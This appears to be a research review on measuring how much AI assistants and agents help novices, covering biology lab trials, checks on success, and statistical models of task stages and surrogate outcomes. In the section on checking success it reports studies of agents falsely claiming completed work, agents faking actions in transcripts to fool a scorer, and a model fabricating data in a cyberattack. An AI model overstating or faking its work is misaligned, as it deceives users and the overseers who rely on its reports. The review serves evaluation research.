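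The estimate for the core sequence moved from below 1 to above 1, although no participant's result had changed, because the model also used other information, including the cell culture results, which contained many more successes. This is reasonable if AI helps with each task to a similar degree, but the success rates for cell culture and cloning give some reason to doubt that. Active Site's summary reports the 5% and 7% completion rates, followed by the model's range for uplift, 0.69 to 2.4 times. A reader could easily mistake that range for the uncertainty in the two percentages, which is much greater.

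Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. More people reached each step with AI than without it, except for the last step in cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the same exception.) An ordinal model, fitted separately to each task, gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

Being ahead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four, so a group that gets an early lead will tend to keep it. The same people also attempted all the tasks, and one group may have had more capable people by chance. The probabilities from the ordinal model are a better guide, and they are much more modest.

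Ten of the 22 steps are also early ones, which record only that someone had started a task or requested materials for it. A chat assistant can produce a list of materials in seconds, so it could help people complete these steps without making them any better at laboratory work. In cloning, people with AI submitted their first request sooner, but they were no quicker to request the correct materials.

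### Materials requested and materials used

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND published a reanalysis of one of those steps. Before the hands-on part of cloning, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. These choices required no laboratory skill, so a chat assistant should have been able to help.

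By the original coding, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task. It seemed that the other 44 had known what to use but failed at the bench, which would make a lack of hands-on skill the main obstacle.

However, the checkpoint gave credit to anyone whose request included the correct pieces, even if they had also asked for several others. Someone who could not tell which pieces were right could pass by ordering a wide selection. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked the participants' notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had started the bench work with a combination that could succeed.

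| Where people with AI stopped in cloning | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Had the wrong materials | 4 | 27 |
| Had the right materials but the wrong method | Not coded | 4 |
| Failed later, during the hands-on work | 44 | 17 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Under the new coding, the apparent success rate in the hands-on part rose from 12 of 56 (21%) to 12 of 29 (41%). The completion rate and the estimated uplift for the task did not change. The reanalysis did change the explanation of why people failed, as the share of failures attributed to bench work fell from about two-thirds to about a quarter.

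Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate may be "as high as 41%", but caution that nobody can know whether the people with the wrong pieces or method would have failed at the bench anyway. There are two further reasons to treat 41% as an upper estimate. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. And because the new coding uses the last attempt, it would misclassify someone who started with the right pieces, failed at the bench, blamed the pieces and switched to the wrong ones. The figures cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether people using the internet alone chose better or worse.

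The reanalysis still makes it hard to attribute the low completion rate mainly to participants' poor practical skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts better. Novices write many such prompts, so a new trial could find more uplift even if people's practical skills had not improved. Uplift could be larger still with an agent, which could compare the DNA sequences itself and give the participant a short list of what to use.

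### Two readings of the trial

One reading is that chat assistants in 2025 gave novices little practical uplift. This reading relies on the primary outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance because a person who fails any core task cannot build the virus. Even if the model's estimate of 1.32 is right, AI access would raise completion from 6.6% to about 9%, and more than nine in ten novices would still fail. Participants' experience also fits this reading. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

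On the other reading, AI helped people make progress that a yes-or-no measure of the core sequence could not capture. The best evidence is from cell culture, where people with AI succeeded sooner and probably more often. The trial may also have understated what AI could do for someone with more practice using it. In METR's post, a personal account, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, says that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. It is unclear whether that held them back, because within the AI group neither heavier use nor more uploads predicted success in cell culture.

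The cloning results count against the more optimistic version of this second reading, in which people who get further will eventually finish. With AI, 22 people reached the cloning milestone and 12 of them went on to succeed; without it, 18 reached the milestone and 14 succeeded. The numbers are small, and the extra people who reached the milestone with AI may have been weaker. Even so, the AI group's early lead did not lead to a higher completion rate within eight weeks.

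Together, the results are consistent with a modest benefit from AI, clearest in cell culture. They are poor evidence that AI made no difference, because the trial could not have detected a modest effect on its primary outcome. They are evidence against the very large effect the organisers had assumed. Righetti concludes that the risk from AI in biology was lower than most experts had thought from test scores alone.

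Some of the forecasters drew the same conclusion. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of them again after telling them the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026. They made that forecast before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many participants had started lab work with the wrong materials, and it now looks low.

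## Checking success and crediting it when an agent does the work

Suppose the tennis organiser tells the researchers that her booking site is finished. She has made a test booking, and the agent has reported that everything works. The researchers still need to find out whether the site works and, if it does, how much of the success to credit to her. In trials of chat assistants, researchers could mostly ignore both questions because participants carried out every step themselves and usually saw where they had failed.

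To find out whether the site works, researchers could rely on what the organiser or the agent reports, have an AI model read the transcript (the record of what the agent did), or test the site themselves.

### What agents report

An agent usually ends its work with a short report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Some of these claims were about details, such as the number of files changed. But in a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

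Such claims often accompany real work. In one session the agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user still didn't have what they had asked for.

Long, tedious tasks seem to make the problem worse. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) told agents to review every file in a collection, for example to audit the security of a billing service. An agent got credit for a file if it saw even one line unique to that file. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent still left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that read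 at least part of every file. Simpler collections of files had not reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates are probably lower for short tasks.

Agents' admissions of failure look more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records. In all nine, the agent had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers with limited time should check the claimed successes first.

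False reports can hinder real attackers too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, such as claiming to have login details that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check every result. Anyone can try a password, but exposing some other false claims takes expertise that a novice lacks.

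### Why a novice may believe a false report

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks provided. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases, although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

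| Programming skill (self-rated) | People | Hidden defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Even the beginners could read and write simple scripts, so people with no programming background would probably do worse. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a trial can't identify false successes from confidence ratings alone.

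People caught more defects just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The samples are small, but task order may affect how many false successes participants notice.

A novice may also have little choice but to trust the agent. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described relying on agents when working with unfamiliar technology. One had released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts relied on a chatbot in a similar way, with only three recorded attempts to verify the data.

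Some errors are invisible to anyone who doesn't understand the method. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals were asked to use an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so without intervention the agent would invent a substitute for leaving, calculate it from several variables, and then "predict" it from the same variables. This circularity made the resulting accuracy of 90% or more meaningless. Two of the eight participants with more expertise in data science noticed the circularity in their own models, and none of the 12 with less expertise did. The less expert group's work was nevertheless more complete on average.

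### Asking a model to read the transcript

A model can read thousands of transcripts cheaply, but confident language may mislead it, as it may a novice. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five models as judges of customer-service agents. A database showed whether each agent had done what it claimed, such as issuing a refund. No judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of true from false successes. Judges were more likely to call a task complete when the agent's last message sounded confident, regardless of what the database showed.

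Those judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. Yang and colleagues tried the newer GPT-6 Astra on the reports they had collected. When they just asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With detailed guidance on what to look for, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same team wrote the guidance and labelled the claims, so the guided results may be better than they would be elsewhere.

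Even a perfect reader can judge only what the transcript contains. If the tennis site loses its bookings overnight, a transcript that ends in the afternoon will not show it. Agents can also tamper with the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions.

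### Testing the result directly

The safest method is to test the end state without relying on reports from the agent or the participant. For the booking site, a researcher could book a court from a different phone, try to book the same court twice, and look for the booking the next morning. Researchers should apply the same tests to the control group. If they relied on reports instead, false claims by agents would raise the apparent success rate only in the group that had agents.

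The test has to check the right thing. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent fixed some software and reported that the live version was "deployed and healthy". The live version was healthy, but it was still the old one, without the fix.

Researchers cannot check the results of some tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a small randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the computer analyses in 20 scientific papers. Agents saved them time and helped them get past obstacles. But the researchers had no verified answers to compare with, so they could not tell whether the reproductions were correct.

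Asking participants whether they think they have finished is still useful, as long as they answer before the test. A completion rate counts everyone whose site is broken as a failure. Participants who know it is broken may keep working and might succeed with more time, but those who believe the agent's false report of success will stop.

### How 400,000 coding sessions ended

In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic could not see what became of people's work or ask whether they were satisfied, so it had a model judge success from the transcripts. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the person had succeeded and also found at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the task. Explicit confirmation from the user also counted as evidence, so "verified" is a weaker standard here than in a trial that tests the end state.

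The model also rated each user's expertise at the task. The percentages below are adjusted so that they compare similar kinds of work.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate or above | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% | 1.9–2.2 | 13–18 points |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% | 1.2 | 14–15 points |

More experienced users succeed about twice as often as novices by the strict measure, but only 1.2 times as often by the loose one, which counts partial success. The gap in percentage points is nearly the same on both measures. The ratio is lower on the loose measure because novices reach at least partial success 77% of the time, so even a group that always succeeded would have a ratio of only 1.3.

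Novices did particularly badly when something went wrong, such as an error or a failed test. In these troubled sessions, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it ended in failure without any code written, though the user may have come back to the project another day. The tasks in experts' troubled sessions were worth about twice as much as novices', so the two groups were probably not stuck on equally hard problems.

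These gaps are not estimates of uplift, because expertise was not randomly assigned and every user had the agent. The same model inferred expertise and success from the same transcripts, which could create part of the link between them. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify. A user who asks for tests will look more expert, and if the tests pass, they will also help the session count as verified. Another sign was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice.

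### Where people new to agents go wrong

Session data show that novices give up more often, but not what they found difficult. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2026), Shome, Krishnan and Das watched 31 people in 2025 who had never used an agent before, although most of them used chatbots often. Participants used the commercial agents Operator or Manus for two tasks, such as planning a short holiday or making slides, with up to 20 minutes for each task. The researchers had chosen easy tasks, and participants generally completed them reasonably well.

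Participants had difficulties from the first instruction. Some described only the first step, expecting to give the others later, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote very long prompts because they feared that an agent would go in the wrong direction.

They also misunderstood what the agent was asking them to do. Operator asked people to take control briefly to log in to a slide-making website. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and one complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me".

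Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many people did not realise that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. When the first result was poor, several thought it would be quicker to start again than to have the agent correct it. Participants were also generous in their judgments, even when tasks failed.

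These were early agents, and newer ones may explain their failures better. The study had no group working without an agent, so it can't show whether people would have done better by hand. The interviewers gave no instructions for the tasks, but they asked participants what they thought was happening. That question, which a novice alone at home would not have been asked, may have helped some participants notice a problem.

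### Recording who did what

To work out how much a participant contributed, researchers need records made during the session:

| What to record | Example from the booking site | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The goal in the participant's own words | "I want members to be able to book a court" | Shows how much the participant specified and how much the agent filled in |
| Interventions | She notices that two people can book the same court | Shows who found and corrected the problem |
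| Approvals and refusals | She approves 12 commands within a few seconds | Quick approval suggests that she did not read them |
| Help from staff | A researcher restarts a frozen program | She might not have finished without it |
| Decisions | She decides that members must log in, and the agent chooses how to store passwords | Shows which choices she made and which she left to the agent |

The first entry is informative only if participants have something left to specify, so it is much less useful when they can paste a detailed task description into the agent.

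A trial could adapt Anthropic's method, in which a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated planning from execution, and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. However, a simple count of decisions gives choosing a colour as much weight as choosing to collect members' payment details.

Ma and colleagues rated whole sessions on a five-level scale, from an agent working autonomously to full human involvement. Two researchers rated the sessions separately and agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.65. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated, so researchers should measure delegation with logs and recordings rather than questionnaires.

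None of these records will yield a fair percentage split. If the organiser could not build the site without the agent, and the agent would have built the wrong site without her, each was necessary. It is more useful to compare the pair with what each can do alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report results for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Here are two invented tasks:

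| Completion rate | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Novices alone | 5% | 5% |
| Agent alone, given only the task description | 60% | 20% |
| Novices with the agent | 60% | 60% |

The uplift is 55 percentage points on both tasks. On task A, novices add nothing to what the agent does alone, while on task B their decisions or corrections make a large difference. Novices can also make the result worse, as in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests. The comparison is fair only if the agent working alone gets the same time and computing budget as the novice-agent pairs.

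### Success by the pair and gains in skill

When the concern is misuse, the success of the novice and agent together can matter even if the novice contributes little and learns nothing, because the harm from a cyberattack does not depend on whether the attacker could explain it. If an agent needs almost no expert guidance, as in RAND's retest, anyone who has access to the agent and is willing to use it could carry out the attack.

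*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates what someone produces with AI from what they can do without it. The gain in skill is K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is their unassisted ability before a period of using AI and K₁ is their unassisted ability afterwards. The formula does not include the quality of the work they produced with AI, so a trial should not count the pair's success as a gain in the novice's skill.

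Performance with AI and later performance without it can move in opposite directions. In a trial that Fan reviews, with about a thousand high-school students, a basic AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unassisted test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people's performance on logic puzzles with AI led to overestimates of how well they would do without it.

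Two of the less expert participants in Ma and colleagues' study produced complete analyses but scored zero on questions about what they had made. The less expert group averaged 22% for understanding and the more expert group 51%. The researchers also gave everyone 30 minutes without AI to improve a flawed plan and find errors in a finished analysis. A novice trial could include a similar exercise before and after the main task, with different material each time. The control group should do it too, because people may improve through practice alone.

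## How the choice of measure changes the estimated uplift

The same trial can show a small or a large uplift depending on the outcome measure, even if the team has verified every result. Help from an AI affects the number of tasks finished, the number of stages passed and the ratings given to plans differently. A simple model of a task shows how much the estimates can differ.

### A task as a chain of stages

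In a simple model, a task has k stages that a participant must pass in order. Everyone without AI has the same chance p of passing each stage, and the result at one stage doesn't affect the chance of passing the next. The probability of finishing is then p^k. If AI raises the chance at every stage from p to q, the completion rate becomes q^k, and the risk ratio for completion is (q/p)^k.

The average number of stages passed is p + p^2 + ... + p^k, because a share p of people pass the first stage, p^2 pass the first two, and so on. With five stages, and an AI that raises the chance at each one from 0.6 to 0.8, the results are:

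| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the first stage | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.3 |
| Average stages passed | 1.38 | 2.69 | 1.31 stages | 1.9 |
| Completed the task | 7.8% | 32.8% | 25 points | 4.2 |

Researchers could accurately report that AI made people 1.3, 1.9 or 4.2 times as successful, depending on what they counted as success.

The completion ratio also grows with the length of the task. With ten stages instead of five, the same AI would raise completion from 0.6% to 10.7%, a ratio of almost 18. But the difference would shrink from 25 percentage points to 10, so the AI would look more powerful by one statistic and less powerful by the other. (This applies to tasks that really are longer. If researchers merely split each stage in two on paper, people pass each half more often and the completion rate stays the same.)

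Small gains at each step can have large effects on long tasks, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues for AI models working alone. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting every step right falls below half at 69 steps. At 99.5%, it falls below half at 139 steps. A test of single steps could easily miss that half-percentage-point improvement, even though it roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete half the time.

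### Help that comes only at the start

Now suppose the last of the five stages is very hard. People without AI pass each of the first four with probability 0.6 and the fifth with probability 0.05. AI raises the first two to 0.9 and does nothing for the rest. This table compares that early help with the even help of the previous example:

| Share of people who passed | Even help: without AI | Even help: with AI | Early help: without AI | Early help: with AI |
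|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 60% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Stage 2 | 36% | 64% | 36% | 81% |
| Stage 3 | 21.6% | 51.2% | 21.6% | 48.6% |
| Stage 4 | 13.0% | 41.0% | 13.0% | 29.2% |
| Stage 5 (finished) | 7.8% | 32.8% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Average stages passed | 1.38 | 2.69 | 1.31 | 2.50 |

The average number of stages rises about 1.9-fold in both cases, but a third of the people with AI finish the task with even help and almost none do with early help. The averages alone would not show this difference, which for a dangerous task would matter more than anything else in the table.

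Counting completions wouldn't be much use in the early-help trial either. With 75 people in each group, the researchers should expect an average of about half a completion without AI and one with it. In about one in five such trials, nobody in either group would finish. The researchers could still find the obstacle by reporting each stage separately. About 22 of the 75 people with AI would reach the last stage, and only about one of them would pass it.

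The completion ratio in the early-help case is 2.25, the product of the ratios at the two stages where AI helped (1.5 × 1.5). It would be the same however hard the other stages were. If people passed the last stage 95% of the time instead of 5%, completion would rise from 12% to 28%, which is also a ratio of 2.25. The increase would be about 15 percentage points instead of less than one.

A stage count can also miss a large effect. Suppose the AI helps only with the hard last stage, raising the chance of passing it from 5% to 60%. The completion rate rises twelvefold, from 0.6% to 7.8%, but the average number of stages passed rises only from 1.31 to 1.38. In the study by Aguirre and colleagues, novices got most of their help on the first questions of each attack chain. The study recommends concentrating measurement on bottlenecks, where a little uplift could quickly increase the number of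 successful attacks.

Late bottlenecks occur in tests of agents too. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks done through web APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange requests and data. In one simulated environment, the models passed only 4.2% of the 20-task runs, but in 90 of the failed runs they had put the system into the correct final state and then given a wrong or incomplete answer. A checkpoint score based on the system's state would have given those runs full marks.

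### When the stages are not independent

The chain model assumes that everyone has the same chance of passing each stage. Real participants differ, so someone who passed the first stage is more likely than average to pass the second. Completion rates are therefore higher than the model predicts, and the completion ratio can be much smaller.

Suppose half the participants pass each stage 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. AI raises the weaker half to 70% and makes no difference to the stronger half. The first-stage results are the same as in the original example, but the others are not:

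| Measure | Everyone alike | Mixed skill |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first stage | 60% to 80% (ratio 1.3) | 60% to 80% (ratio 1.3) |
| Average stages passed | 1.38 to 2.69 (ratio 1.9) | 2.06 to 2.81 (ratio 1.4) |
| Completed the task | 7.8% to 32.8% (ratio 4.2) | 29.6% to 37.9% (ratio 1.3) |

When participants vary in skill, the ratio for completion is slightly smaller than the ratio for stage count. Most of those who finish are strong participants who would have finished anyway, and weaker participants complete the task only 17% of the time, even with a 70% chance of passing each stage. So completion doesn't always give the largest ratio, and researchers who know only the single-stage ratio cannot calculate the completion ratio by raising it to a power.

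Wan and colleagues tested the formula directly, because their models attempted each task both separately and as part of a chain. The prediction from multiplying the separate success rates was that the models would pass 41.4% of 20-task chains, but they passed 74.4%. These figures leave out two families of chains in which many cells had no successes. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every earlier step. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, since a model that handles the early part of a workflow tends to handle the later part as well.

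Predicting success on a chain of tasks from pass rates on separate tasks can greatly overstate the difference between models. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate tasks and GPT-5.4 mini passed 76.7%. If each model's chance of finishing a 20-task chain were its average pass rate raised to the twentieth power, GPT-5.5 would be about 70 times as likely as GPT-5.4 mini to finish. Its observed success rate on the 20-task chains was 1.7 times as high.

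The gap between models also depends on how repeated attempts are scored. Each model tried every task five times. The best and worst models are seven points apart (92.3% and 85.4%) if one success in five is enough, but 44 points apart if all five attempts must succeed. A trial would presumably also find smaller differences between agents if novices could retry until something worked than if they had to succeed every time.

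The simple chain also leaves out recovery from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^k as only a baseline, because an agent can fix an error and carry on, while an undetected error can make later steps more likely to fail. If people in the 60% chain notice half of their failures and try once more, their chance of passing each stage rises to 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) and completion rises from 7.8% to 19.3%, even though they are no better at the work itself.

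### The length of the task

Success may also fall with task length at different rates for people and agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that METR's data on agents fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord changed his mind after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he accepts that the risk falls as a task continues, and that it falls faster for humans than for agents.

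Hamilton's curves have a shape parameter, which is 1 if the risk is constant and lower if it declines. The estimates are about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. Here is what those values imply for a person and an agent who are equally likely to finish a one-hour task:

| Length of task | Constant risk | Agent (0.6) | Human (0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
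| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The agent is ahead by 10 points on the short task and behind by about 14 on the long one. A study that compared people with agents could therefore find an advantage for either, depending only on task length. These curves describe people and agents working separately, so they don't predict how novices with agents would do. Ord warns that estimates for very short and very long tasks are highly uncertain, because another curve fits the data about equally well and gives quite different answers there.

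As in the mixed-skill example, the risk could be falling even if no individual becomes more reliable as a task goes on. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that if each person has a constant risk but some have a higher one than others, the group's risk will decline, because the people most likely to fail do so early.

### When a plan can stand in for the work

A plan rating is a less direct measure of completion than a stage count, because nobody has carried out any of the plan. Medical trials have long used similar substitutes. For example, a heart drug trial may measure blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks would take years and thousands more patients.

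Under the strict definition Prentice (1989) proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, a surrogate outcome is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To apply this, Prentice required the surrogate to predict the true outcome and to capture the whole effect of the treatment, meaning that among patients with the same surrogate result, the true outcome should not depend on which treatment they received.

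A surrogate outcome can mislead when the treatment also affects the final outcome by another route. In cancer trials, doctors may use tumour shrinkage as a surrogate for survival. If a drug shrinks tumours but its side effects kill some patients, then patients whose tumours shrank equally will have different chances of survival with and without the drug. American regulators approved the lung-cancer drug gefitinib in 2003 because it shrank tumours, then barred its use in new patients in 2005 after two studies found no significant survival benefit.

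In an uplift trial, the surrogate is the plan rating and the true outcome is completion. Prentice's condition requires that two people whose plans have the same rating be equally likely to finish the task, even if only one of them has AI. That can be true only if the AI helps people finish solely by improving their plans.

The invented figures below illustrate both cases. In all three AI groups, the share of people with a good plan rises from 20% to 60%.

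| Group | People with a good plan | Completion with a good plan | Completion with a poor plan | Completion overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Chat assistant that helps only with the plan | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Chat assistant that mostly makes plans look better | 60% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Agent that carries out the task | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A trial that rated plans would find a threefold improvement with all three AI systems. Completion doubles with the first chat assistant, falls slightly with the second and rises eightfold with the agent. Prentice required only that a surrogate correctly show whether there is an effect, because requiring it to show the size would have been much harder to apply. Only the first chat assistant meets this condition, and its plan ratio of 3 still overstates the completion ratio of 2.

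The second chat assistant resembles the AI research ideas that Si and colleagues studied, which lost their advantage once people carried them out. Real chat assistants probably fall between the first and the second. They also help people interpret error messages during the work, and a rating of the original plan would miss that help, so the condition holds only approximately for them.

Plan quality is a poor proxy for completion when participants use an agent, because the agent runs the commands itself and someone with a poor plan may finish anyway. If the agent group's plans in the table had been no better than the control group's, a trial that scored only plans would have found no uplift, even though completion rose by 70 points. Such a trial can also overstate uplift if an agent writes an excellent plan for a task that it cannot carry out.

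*The Default Trap* (2026) offers some evidence that a plan can influence an agent's work without deciding the outcome. In tests on retail and airline tasks, giving agents a plan strongly steered their early choices, by 82 to 100 points on the paper's measure. Task success changed by −6.7 to +5.1 points, and none of the intervals clearly excluded zero. However, the intervals were wide enough to include effects that would matter in practice, so the tests do not show that plans are irrelevant.

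Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for comparing two blood-pressure drugs but a bad one for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, even proof that plan ratings are reliable for chat assistants would not justify using them for agents. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* summarises a later approach, which requires that a treatment can change the true outcome only if it also changes the surrogate. An agent that finishes the job for someone whose plan is no better breaks that rule too.

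Stages can also serve as surrogates, and the chain examples show the limits of Prentice's criterion. With early help, people who have passed stage 2 have a 1.8% chance of finishing with or without AI, so passing stage 2 meets the criterion. With even help, it fails the criterion because their chance of finishing is 21.6% without AI and 51.2% with it. The surrogate is therefore formally valid in the case where extra early progress leads to hardly any extra completions.

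Evidence from medicine suggests that surrogates exaggerate effects more often than they hide them. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2013) compared 84 trials that used surrogates with 101 similar trials that measured how patients felt, functioned or survived. The surrogate trials favoured the treatment 62% of the time, against 37% for the others, and their estimated effects were about 47% larger (95% confidence interval 7% to 101%). After further adjustment for whether each trial ran at a single hospital, the difference in effect size fell to 28% and could have been due to chance.

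Shrinking plan-based estimates of uplift by a similar percentage would be a mistake for agents, because the larger danger is that the plan misses most of what the AI does. It might be reasonable for chat assistants.

### Comparing chatbot plans with agents' completed tasks

The 2024 trials found little or no significant improvement in plans for biological attacks. In 2026, an agent solved all of RAND's cyber challenges. AI became far more capable in those two years, but comparing these results does not show how much more capable, or how much uplift grew, because nearly everything else about the studies also differed.

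| Comparison | Measure | Model | Task | Interface | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 biology plan trials and RAND's agent retest | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| RAND's cyber trial and its agent retest | Much the same | Changed | Same | Changed | Changed |
| Agent and chatbot in the student web-page trial | Same | Same | Same | Changed | Same |

If measure, model, task and interface can each be old or new, there are 16 possible combinations. The 2024 trials and the agent retest differ in all four factors and cover only two of these combinations. With no data on the other 14, statistical adjustment cannot separate how much each change contributed.

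Several conclusions that people might draw from the first comparison are therefore invalid:

- **Subtracting or dividing the results.** A gain of 0.9 points on a ten-point scale and a completion rate of 100% are in different units. Statisticians can convert average scores and success rates to a common scale, as *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* did for drug trials. The conversion changes the units without making a plan rating measure completion.
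- **Reading the change as a trend.** Some of the apparent increase may come from the switch from rated plans to finished tasks. An agent tested in 2024 might have shown some uplift on completion that the plan trials could not detect, and a 2026 chat assistant might still show little uplift on plans.
- **Using the old plan results as reassurance.** A small effect on plans in 2024 says little about what novices could finish with an agent, even one built on the same model.
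- **Multiplying the two.** Someone might treat plan uplift as the planning half of the problem and the agent's success rate as the execution half. But the agent did its own planning in the retest, so its success rate already includes both.

Comparing RAND's trial with the retest by Sperisen and colleagues is much safer, because both used the same challenges. But the model and the interface both changed. To separate their effects, researchers would have to give some novices the newer model as a chat assistant and others the older model as an agent.

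The student web-page trial comes closest to isolating the effect of the interface because both of its tools ran on the same model, but it compared an agent with a deliberately limited chatbot.

Trials from the same period can be just as hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions on a computer, while Hong and colleagues found no increase in completed laboratory work. AI may help with knowledge but not with practical work, but the measure also changed, from accuracy on questions to completion of all three tasks. That change alone probably doesn't explain the contrast, since equal help at every stage of a chain would normally raise the ratio of completion rates with and without AI. However, differences in skill among participants can shrink that ratio, and the laboratory estimate was very uncertain.

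Drug researchers face a similar problem. After regulators approve a drug based on a surrogate outcome, later trials may measure what happens to patients. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* found that these later trials seldom tested exactly the same treatment and control as the original trials, which made it hard to tell how well the surrogate had predicted the benefit.

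### Scoring the same people three ways

To isolate the effect of the measure, researchers need to score the same participants on the same task in all three ways. Suppose 200 novices set out to build the tennis club's booking site. A random half get an agent, and the other half have only the internet. Everyone hands in a written plan before building starts. The researchers record which checkpoints each participant passes while building, then test whether the finished site takes bookings and keeps them.

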